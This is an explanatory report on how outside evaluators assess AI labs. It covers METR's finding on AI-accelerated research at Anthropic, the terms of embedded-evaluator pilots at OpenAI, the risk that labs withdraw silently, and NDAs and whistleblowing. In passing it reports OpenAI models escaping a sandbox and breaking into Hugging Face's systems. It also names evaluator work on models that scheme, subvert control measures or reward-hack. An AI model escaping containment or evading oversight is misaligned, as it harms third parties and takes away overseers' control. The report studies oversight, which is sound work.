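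News coverage left out some of this detail. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports in one line that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. That is a fair summary, but it omits the restriction to well-specified tasks and the range from 1.3 to 3.

### What access revealed

The evaluators' greatest advantage over outsiders was that they could see unreleased models. A lab's public launches show when customers got each model, but the lab's staff may have been using it for months by then. METR obtained the dates when most Anthropic employees got access to models, so it could put released and unreleased models on the same timeline.

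Including the internal models changed the result. Mowshowitz explains that the public models alone fitted a story in which Anthropic's Mythos model was a single large jump and the pace of progress otherwise stayed the same. He thinks that story no longer works once the internal models are added, which raises the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Brinsa says more cautiously that adding them makes a lasting change look more plausible than a one-off jump. Either way, an outsider with excellent judgement could have reached the wrong conclusion because the most recent points were missing from the graph.

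The interviews suggested possible reasons for the trend. One researcher said that colleagues had left some ideas untested when coding each one would take a day or two, and that with AI they now tried far more of them. METR could not have learned this from a benchmark score. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also looked for bottlenecks, such as a resource shortage, and found no obvious ones that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

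Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private writing. In the public version of its *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, Anthropic wrote that AI had considerably sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a less certain private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that the private version's figures for one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

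A factor of 1.97 is less than two, so the public statement was literally consistent with that indicator. But most readers of "not yet by a factor of 2" would imagine a figure further below two, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic could reply that it thought its estimate was on the high side. It had also given METR the private version, and outsiders would not otherwise have known about the difference.

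The gap between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic's own safety policy uses the number two. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the policy in force since July 2026 contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it when its models are improving, or it expects them to improve, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

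METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a companion to its main assessment, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early warning threshold. In the same week, Anthropic told investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR, read the main assessment as showing that Anthropic had already met it.

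Her reading may be right, but METR's estimate does not fully confirm it. METR compared recent progress with the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI made much difference. If Anthropic once sustained a faster rate than METR's average, it would have to progress at more than twice that average to reach the threshold.

### What readers could not check

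Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including key intermediate measurements, estimates of how quickly Anthropic's training methods were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. So readers learned that METR saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration, but not which obstacles it had considered.

They also could not see why METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, because, as Cotra points out, the reasons were redacted. Cotra is an insider at METR, but she had not worked on the project or read the full version, so she had the same evidence on this question as any other reader. Her position illustrates Merton's point that people belong to several groups at once.

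Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the material was commercially sensitive and would help competitors speed up. In its October announcement about outside evaluators, Anthropic had also mentioned information that could help malicious actors. It presented evaluators as a partial solution because they could see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions about it.

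The explanation is believable, because the best evidence about why a lab is speeding up often describes how to speed up. A competitor would want to know which bottlenecks Anthropic had overcome. But the same explanation would also cover material that was merely embarrassing, and readers cannot tell the two apart. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

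One gap came from an unfinished check rather than a redaction. METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. On this question, METR ended up knowing little more than the public.

### How people misjudge their own speed

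Many claims about AI speeding up research began with staff describing their own work. METR had good reason to be wary of such descriptions because it had tested some in 2025.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked for years on large, well-known software projects. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks from those projects, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. The researchers randomly decided whether the programmer could use AI tools for each task. This let them compare similar work with and without AI, which nobody can do by looking back over an ordinary week.

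The programmers expected AI to make them 24% faster, and after finishing, they still believed it had made them about 20% faster. Their tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. They were experts on their own code and had just done the work, but they were wrong about whether AI had helped or hindered them. Outside experts in economics and machine learning predicted even larger gains than the programmers had.

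One of the 16 developers in the METR study wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that the result surprised them and that they now have less confidence in their sense of going faster. They also warned against generalising too far, since the trial covered a particular moment and a selected group of people and tasks.

The warning was sensible. The trial used the tools of early 2025, so it no longer shows what AI can do, and METR's later work points the other way. In a follow-up, returning programmers were an estimated 18% faster with AI and newly recruited ones 4% faster, though both estimates were too uncertain to rule out no effect. METR (2026) thought these figures were probably too low. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the study missed the tasks on which AI helped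 most. The method that had exposed the error in 2025 was becoming harder to use, because fewer people would agree to work without AI.

The trial is still good evidence that skilled people can misjudge AI's effect on work they have just completed, and it is not obvious that better tools would fix this. Part of the difficulty is deciding whether to count speed or value. In a survey published in May 2026, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of the work (METR, 2026). The gap may arise because people use AI to quickly finish tasks they would not otherwise have bothered to do.

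Anthropic's staff have given larger numbers, putting the gain from Mythos at about four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be just as well off with no AI at all if each technical employee could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The author thought it very unlikely that AI was helping that much. People answering a quick poll probably don't have such an exact definition in mind.

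By October 2026 the number had grown. Staff voting with emoji in informal Slack polls said on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Brinsa adds that the staff were answering a different question from METR's, because an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for computing power, and may then show nothing useful.

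Cotra argues that 12 and 2 are nevertheless compatible. A model's capabilities depend on training compute and on how well researchers use it. If both had contributed equally to past progress and compute kept growing at its old rate, researchers would have to improve their methods three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra works with a range of two to three.

Better methods require both researchers' time and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes a simple economic model in which the two matter about equally, so that output grows with the square root of each. If computing power for experiments stays fixed, improving methods two to three times as fast takes four (2²) to nine (3²) times as much effective labour. She then allows for good ideas becoming harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and arrives at roughly ten times as much, close to the figure in the polls.

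The agreement is interesting, but it only weakly confirms her calculation. Squaring the starting figure makes the result very sensitive to it, and Cotra says the true number could be substantially higher or lower. A poll average of five or six would also have looked roughly consistent with her result.

Thomas Kwa, another METR researcher, tried to avoid relying on self-reports by starting with the amount of code produced. Anthropic had reported that each contributor merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) combined this figure with standard economic assumptions and inferred that AI coding tools had more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagreed. The inference depends on a line of code being as useful and as concise as it used to be, which outsiders cannot check without seeing the code.

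### When a survey invites the answer

The programmers in the 2025 trial gave AI too much credit. Anthropic's staff may have been tempted to give it too little when the company asked them whether a model was dangerously capable. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR's criticism, published in May, concerned both how Anthropic asked the questions and who answered them.

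The most important survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* noted that an employee who chose this might have meant almost no chance or 49%. It recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

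The wording may also have steered employees, because it made the convenient answer obvious. The survey's title named the safety level at stake, and its introduction said their answers were a main input in deciding whether the model had reached it. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see".

Five of the 16 nevertheless gave a more worrying answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, but not the people whose answers were reassuring. It reported that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Checking only the unwelcome answers is risky even without pressure, because any corrections will tend to make the results more reassuring.

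Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR objected that the company had counted a missing answer as a no. It dropped this objection from an updated version of its review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, largely because of evidence from outside Anthropic. METR had tested the model itself, and the public had been using it for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Even a well-designed survey of 16 Anthropic employees could not have supplied the evidence from public use, because customers try a released model on far more kinds of work than the lab's staff do.

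Outsiders did less well at predicting the acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial one, and that Ryan Greenblatt of the nonprofit Redwood Research had expected AI to speed things up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. People at the labs had been saying publicly for some time that progress was speeding up. They had an obvious interest in saying so, and METR and others were right to doubt lab staff's estimates of their own productivity. But the staff had seen the unreleased models, and they were right about the direction of the trend.

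## What do labs give outside researchers, and what do they ask in return?

METR could study Anthropic's unreleased models only because Anthropic agreed to share the data, and Anthropic then decided how much of the evidence readers would see. Companies made similar access deals with outside researchers before anyone was embedded at an AI lab. One of the best documented deals involved Facebook and Instagram.

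### Meta's election studies

In 2020 Meta, then called Facebook, agreed to let outside academics study how its platforms affected that year's US presidential election. Talia Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team, which worked alongside Meta's researchers. In one experiment, the researchers replaced the algorithm that ranks posts with a newest-first feed for users who had consented. Over three months these users saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, but their political attitudes barely changed.

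The academics took no pay from Meta, registered their plans in advance and had the final say over the text of their papers. Meta could object on privacy or legal grounds, but not because it disliked a result. But Meta funded the research, kept the raw data and had its own staff process it.

Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, was the project's independent observer. In *Independence by Permission* (2023), an essay in the journal Science, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but advised against using the project as a model. Meta had influenced which studies the team worked on first. The academics also relied on Meta's staff to explain how its systems worked and what data existed, which made it hard to request data the staff hadn't told them about.

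A dispute the following year showed why that matters. Bagchi and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?* that Meta had made emergency changes to its ranking algorithm around the election, while the experiment was running, which reduced the share of untrustworthy news in ordinary users' feeds. The academics had therefore compared the newest-first feed with a normal feed that contained unusually little untrustworthy news, and their result may not hold at other times.

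Unpaid researchers with full editorial control can still depend heavily on a company if it holds the data and helps choose the questions. AI labs have since made agreements with evaluators that differ on all of these points.

### From remote testing to a desk in the building

Until 2026, outside evaluators mostly tested AI models remotely, shortly before release. OpenAI set out its usual terms in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers signed NDAs, and OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. OpenAI offered all of them payment that did not depend on the results, and some declined it.

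OpenAI also published extracts from its contracts. One defined confidential information to include the tester's work product and the contract's terms, so a tester might have needed permission to tell readers what it had agreed to. The right to approve a report's accuracy is also broad, since a company can sincerely believe that an unwelcome finding is inaccurate. OpenAI pointed to several reports that evaluators had published after its review, but readers cannot tell how the review changed them.

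METR got better terms in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before answering), and non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public information it could release. METR then wrote a public report on all four. It sent them a draft a week before publication, but they had no right to approve it.

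The companies could also keep findings from the public by leaving the pilot. Until a company approved the release of its information, it could leave for any reason, and METR would not announce its departure. The report names four companies, and readers cannot tell from that list whether a fifth started and left.

METR said it offered this because its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. For example, METR set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any careful author would cut such claims, but METR may not have held flattering claims to the same standard. METR stands by its conclusions. One reader commented that the report showed the limits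 of voluntary evaluation, because the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company does.

An incident that summer increased pressure for closer scrutiny. During internal testing, OpenAI's models escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

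In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators on an ongoing basis. OpenAI's Sam Altman followed on 12 September by promising employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their developers, welcomed the pledges in its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) but warned that they might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if labs ignored their findings.

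On 22 September OpenAI published four areas for assessors to cover and seven principles for their work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the principles included time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers commonly give software companies this time because publishing an unfixed flaw can help attackers. That reason for delay is weaker when the finding is that a manager ignored a warning, because no attacker could use it.

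Anthropic's October terms barred evaluators from holding equity in the company and allowed Anthropic to withhold sensitive evidence. METR's assessment, published soon afterwards, showed how much evidence a company can withhold under such terms.

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks differ considerably:

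- Apollo Research is placing six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that they will investigate whether models try to subvert the measures that keep them aligned and under control.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training that rewards a model for good results), including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on another test of the company's monitoring.
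- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model games its grading instead of doing the task.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

### The terms side by side

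The table compares METR's two assessments with the Apollo and Transluce pilots. Most of the Transluce details come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at four companies | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | One month, February to March 2026 | Eleven weeks, August to October 2026 | Four months | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
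| Systems seen | Most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought | Data on test scores, staffing, AI use and computing power, but no hands-on use of unreleased models | Selected released and unreleased models, training data, test results and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only, plus selected tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| Staff interviews | Company staff supplied information | About fifteen interviews | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others | None listed in the announcement |
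| Internal messages | Not among the access METR lists | Results of some informal Slack polls | No internal Slack | No internal Slack |
| Payment | None, under METR's usual policy | None, but free use of Anthropic's models | OpenAI's 2025 policy was to offer payment, never tied to results | None; OpenAI covers computing costs, devices and workspace |
| Redaction | Companies could remove or anonymise non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information; no public results on internal-only models |
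| Meta-transparency | METR flagged redactions it judged highly relevant to its conclusions | A table of important evidence METR could and could not discuss | May explain its conditions and the effect of redactions | May report what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how this affected its conclusions |
| Ending it early | Any company could leave silently before approving its information | Anthropic could refuse requests, and dropped one topic midway | OpenAI's protocols include dispute resolution | Disputes can go to executives and a board committee; the announcement has no exit terms |

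Meta-transparency is an evaluator's right to tell readers what it could not see or publish, and how that affects its conclusions. It is the clearest improvement on the 2025 contracts, whose terms were confidential. Readers who know that OpenAI refused a request for monitoring records can give less weight to a conclusion about monitoring. But the right doesn't supply the missing evidence, and evaluators can report a refusal only if they knew enough to ask. Meta's academics, for example, could not have complained about missing details of the emergency changes to the algorithm unless they knew about the changes.

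The ban on publishing results from internal-only models is the most restrictive term in the table. Access to unreleased models was a large part of the case for embedding evaluators. Readers of Transluce's report will learn how well OpenAI's tests worked on models that were already public. Unreleased models may behave differently, and only OpenAI and its overseers would know.

Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can also raise concerns with it directly. This is valuable if the committee is willing to act on bad news, though the public will find it hard to judge whether it has acted.

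Labs also place conditions on the people who come in. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Its protocols for all four assessors include cooling-off periods, which usually restrict where people can work next. A lab would want these because an evaluator who has seen its training methods would be useful to a competitor. They also make the job less attractive, since the field is small and most of the other employers are AI companies.

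### When an employee tells an evaluator something

Apollo's agreement has an unusual rule, described in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo cannot publish information based on discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

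Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo evaluator over lunch that the team switched off a monitoring system for a weekend because it was slowing down an urgent training run. Apollo could ask OpenAI to confirm this in a formal statement. If its access covers the monitoring logs, it could also look for a gap in them and publish what it finds. If neither works, Apollo cannot report the engineer's account. It can say only that OpenAI declined to attest to something and that Apollo's conclusions about monitoring are weaker as a result.

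There are decent reasons for a rule like this. Engineers pass on rumours and misremember dates, and a casual remark can look like an official admission in a report. A formal statement is also more reliable than a remark, because the company has endorsed it and will suffer if it proves false. Staff may also speak more freely if they know nobody will quote them without a further check.

Apollo's rule gives OpenAI a say in whether the public hears what its own employees told an independent evaluator. The rule does more harm to findings that evaluators can get only by talking to people than to facts that leave a record, such as a switched-off monitor. For example, if three researchers separately report that a manager brushed aside their worries about a test, there may be no document that proves it, and OpenAI may not want to attest to it. A journalist would normally regard three consistent accounts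 as a strong story, but under Apollo's rule they might not count as independent proof, since all three came from discussions with employees.

Asking for an attestation also tells the company what someone said. When only a few people have approval to speak to evaluators, managers may be able to guess who it was. Staff had new reason to think about this in autumn 2026, when three dismissed researchers alleged that OpenAI had punished them for speaking out about safety, which the company denied (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

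### Is this employee-level access?

Altman had promised employee-like access, but several safety researchers thought the November agreements fell far short of it. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, who said the assessors' scopes were very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Von Arx thought interviews mattered because staff can point out what evaluators have missed.

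Von Arx also objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack. This is probably the most important restriction after the limits on interviews. Employees write to colleagues to get work done, without choosing their words for an evaluator. Their messages also show what they knew at the time, as Yung-Hsuan Wu's proposed ethnographic records would, and can lead an evaluator to questions nobody would have thought to prepare.

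OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluation has no standards yet and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list and seek statements from the company about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

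Much of this reply is reasonable. A pilot can start with limited access, and the assessors are getting material that almost no outsider had seen before. A large company's Slack also contains trade secrets, customers' problems and private matters about staff, most of them irrelevant to safety. But the access is still not comparable to an employee's, and Transluce says so about its own. OpenAI could have opened the channels of the teams under assessment and kept some others closed, which would have protected most of the private material.

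Mowshowitz draws much the same distinction. He is glad that OpenAI has voluntarily invited credible organisations to do valuable work, but he concludes that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling separate commitments, the White House Accord, and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that OpenAI is backing away from it, though he hopes the pilots will lead to fuller access. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details.

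Narrow access also limits what an evaluator can conclude. Apollo has organised its work around four claims: that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it if they did. Evidence could support each claim, contradict it or leave it unresolved. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Nightingale researchers warned in early December that the restrictions might leave Apollo without a definitive finding.

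An open finding would still be useful if readers understood it, but headlines could turn "Apollo found no attempts at subversion" into "OpenAI's models do not attempt subversion." How much the first statement supports the second depends on how likely Apollo was to find an attempt if there had been one. If Apollo saw a random tenth of the relevant records, it would probably miss a single attempt but would almost certainly catch at least one of a hundred. These estimates would not hold if OpenAI chose the records.

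### Testing the agreements against outside standards

OpenAI was right that there was no settled standard, but it had proposals to work from. In its September open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asked labs to meet five minimum conditions. The agreements meet some of these conditions more fully than others.

- Evaluators should be independent of the labs and keep full editorial control. Transluce keeps control of its report, subject to the restrictions on publication, and takes no payment. Goodfire is a more doubtful case. Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down, which is some evidence that it values its independence.
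- Labs should embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree. OpenAI has four. However, each has its own subject, so they will seldom examine the same evidence and have the chance to disagree about it.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms, and have unfiltered access to the company's board. Redactions should expire, and should protect only intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Transluce has good access to the board. But OpenAI can ask it to redact "other non-public information", a far wider category, and the announcement sets no date on which redactions lapse.
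- Labs should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators should have funding that would survive such conclusions. Transluce's announcement mentions no protection against lawsuits or against a refusal to invite it back. It will be writing its report on the pilot at about the time it hopes to settle the terms of the larger assessment.
- Evaluators should have the same access as a lab's own highly privileged employees, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff. None of OpenAI's agreements appears to provide this.

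Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, and two senior colleagues signed the letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms that fell short of what they had called for. This is understandable, since Transluce will learn more from six weeks of partial access than from none, but it shows how little bargaining power evaluators have when the lab can refuse.

Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation GovAI, divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions: which systems evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms govern the visit, what they publish, and where they can take concerns that the lab has not resolved.

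They recommend first examining the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and the alignment of the models. OpenAI's four agreements concentrate on alignment and monitoring, and none appears to be mainly about security controls. This is surprising because the models in the Hugging Face incident had got past this kind of restriction.

Evaluators can gather information from a lab's computer systems, documents and people. The GovAI paper recommends that they get whatever they ask for unless the lab gives them a specific reason for refusing. Under the OpenAI agreement, Transluce can request more access and OpenAI decides. The two rules could lead to the same access in practice, but the GovAI rule requires the lab to explain each refusal, and an evaluator can challenge a bad explanation.

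The answers differ more on duration and timing. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and extra investigations after serious incidents. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce have fixed lengths, so its staff know when the evaluators will arrive and leave. A lab could tidy up before they arrive or postpone a risky project until they leave. Even an honest lab will change its models and safeguards within months, so a report on tests done in December may not accurately describe the lab's systems in June. The ongoing arrangement Amodei promises is closer to what Charnock and colleagues recommend. Their paper also lists unannounced visits as an option, but all of these agreements set the evaluators' visits in advance.

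The paper's proposed terms have much in common with those in the Forum's letter. It recommends that labs and evaluators agree in advance on access, security, independence and legal protection. It would also give the lab a narrow right to redact sensitive information from what evaluators publish, and have evaluators tell readers whether the redactions were material. The Apollo agreement is fairly close to this, except on what evaluators must tell readers about redactions.

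Concerns that a lab does not resolve could go to a senior employee, the board or another oversight body, or a government agency. The route in Transluce's announcement ends with the board committee. Charnock and colleagues would add government for particularly serious concerns once embedded assessments have matured. They note that regulators already send people into banks, nuclear plants and meat factories. A board can overrule executives, but it has a duty to the organisation and may be reluctant to publicise a problem that would damage it.

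### Reports that never appear

An unpublished report conceals more than redaction or limited access does. When outside researchers leave without publishing their findings, readers lose the whole assessment and can't tell that anything is missing.

Suppose that evaluators carry out 100 assessments of AI labs, and 30 reach unfavourable conclusions. The labs allow all 70 favourable reports to be published, but in half of the unfavourable cases the lab anticipates the result and withdraws from the assessment without announcing it. The public then sees 85 reports, of which 15, or about 18%, are unfavourable, when the true figure is 30%. Readers would get a much too favourable impression of the labs even if every published report were completely accurate.

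If a share *u* of assessments is unfavourable and a share *s* of those goes unpublished, the unfavourable share among published reports is *u*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *us*). With *u* at 0.3 and *s* at 0.5, this is 0.15 / 0.85, or about 0.18 instead of the true 0.3. Publishing more reports does not reduce this error. Readers could correct it only if they knew how many assessments went unpublished, and a silent exit hides that number.

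Now suppose that evaluators must announce every exit, even if they cannot give reasons. Readers see 85 reports and 15 exits, so they know that between 15 and 30 of the 100 assessments were unfavourable, depending on how many evaluators left with unfavourable findings. In this example, the true number is 30.

Real exits would be harder to interpret, since a lab might also leave because of a merger, a security scare or a shortage of staff. If 10% of the labs heading for a favourable report left for such reasons, there would be 78 published reports, 15 of them unfavourable, and 22 exits. Readers could then place the true number of unfavourable assessments between 15 and 37 out of 100. This range is wide, but it contains the right answer, whereas readers would estimate 19% from the published reports alone.

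Disclosure would also change how labs behave. In this version, 15 of the 22 labs that left (about 68%) were heading for an unfavourable report, compared with 30% of all the labs assessed. Readers who knew this would see an unexplained exit as a bad sign. A lab expecting a mildly critical report might then prefer to let it come out, and a lab leaving for an innocent reason would have grounds to explain itself. However, some labs might refuse to take part if exits were disclosed. METR offered the silent exit in a first pilot with four companies that had no obligation to join, and they may not all have joined without it.

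The figures are invented, and nobody outside the process knows how often labs withdraw. The calculation also leaves out the influence a lab has over a report just by being able to withdraw at any time, since the evaluator needs it to stay. METR's account of its own reluctance to challenge redactions suggests that this happened to some degree in the pilot.

Drug trials had a similar problem because companies tended to publish the successes and shelve the failures. Medical journals responded by refusing to publish trials that had not been entered in a public register before they began. Announcing embedded assessments in advance can serve the same purpose. Transluce published its terms in November 2026, weeks before its staff were due to start work, and Apollo announced that it would produce two reports. If any of this work fails to appear in 2027, readers will know that it is missing and whom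 to ask about it.

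## When can insiders legally speak, and what happens to those who do?

Outside evaluators can negotiate terms with a lab before they arrive, and some now publish those terms. Employees usually sign a standard contract when they join, and sometimes another when they leave. What they feel able to say depends on those contracts, on the whistleblower laws that override parts of them, and on whether they can afford to lose the job.

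### Secrets and criticism

A lab's NDA can bar staff from revealing model designs, training methods, unreleased test results and business plans, and the ban normally continues after they leave. It cannot cover information that is already public or the general skills an engineer takes to the next job.

US law also stops companies from using NDAs to block certain reports to the authorities. Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules bar companies from using confidentiality agreements to keep someone from reporting a possible securities violation. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected legal violation. A court can also order a witness to answer questions about confidential matters, though it may keep the answers out of the public record.

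These exceptions give little protection to an engineer who wants to speak to a journalist, or who is worried about conduct that is lawful. Judging what counts as "confidential" can also take a lawyer, so cautious people probably keep quiet about more than their contracts require.

A non-disparagement clause forbids criticism of a company, even when the criticism reveals no secret. An engineer bound by one could leave a lab and tell a podcast that managers listened whenever she raised a safety problem. The same clause would bar a former colleague from saying that managers ignored him, though neither remark contains a trade secret.

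The two kinds of term therefore distort the public record differently. With an NDA, everyone can see that nobody from the lab discusses how it trained its models. The lab can choose to release only flattering facts, but readers at least know that it is choosing. With a non-disparagement clause, insiders can still discuss the lab but can't criticise it, so the public discussion looks complete even though it is too favourable.

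Employers have ordinary reasons for wanting non-disparagement clauses. A company that pays a departing worker extra money hopes to end any dispute, and sometimes it promises not to criticise the worker either. But defamation law already covers damaging falsehoods, so the clause mainly adds a restriction on opinions and true statements.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that OpenAI's exit paperwork threatened departing employees with the loss of equity they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. Those who signed also had to keep the promise secret. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo put nearly $2 million at risk by not signing.

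Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to cancel vested equity. Some of them carried his signature, though that does not prove he had read the relevant clause. Under other documents, departing employees had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their equity. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the occasional sales where they could turn their equity into cash, so someone might keep a stake but be unable to sell it.

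Within days OpenAI told former staff that it would not cancel their vested equity. It released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them, and said it would drop those terms from its standard exit paperwork.

Altman may well have been right that OpenAI never took anyone's equity, but the threat of losing it could still have kept former employees quiet. The secrecy term also kept the public from knowing whether a contract had affected a former employee's choice to praise OpenAI or say nothing before May 2024, and the reversal could not fully repair that damage.

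In July 2024 Anthropic's Sam McCandlish acknowledged that, like OpenAI, Anthropic had used these clauses in some of its severance agreements. He said that the company was removing them, that people who had signed one were free to say so, and that it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns.

The same month, the Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements. They alleged that the company had made staff get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and waive the rewards the SEC pays for useful tips. The SEC was concerned with securities law rather than AI safety, but its rule against silencing witnesses also applies to private companies. OpenAI answered that its whistleblower policy protected employees' legal rights and that it had already changed its exit process. The complaint was an allegation,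 and the SEC rarely discusses an investigation before bringing a case.

### The right to warn

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them signed anonymously. Confidentiality agreements, they wrote, "block us from voicing our concerns", and ordinary whistleblower law did not help because many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

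- A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, and will not retaliate by withholding vested economic benefits.
- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take such concerns to its board, to regulators and to a suitable independent organisation.
- It will support open criticism, and let staff raise risk-related concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided they protect trade secrets.
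- It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

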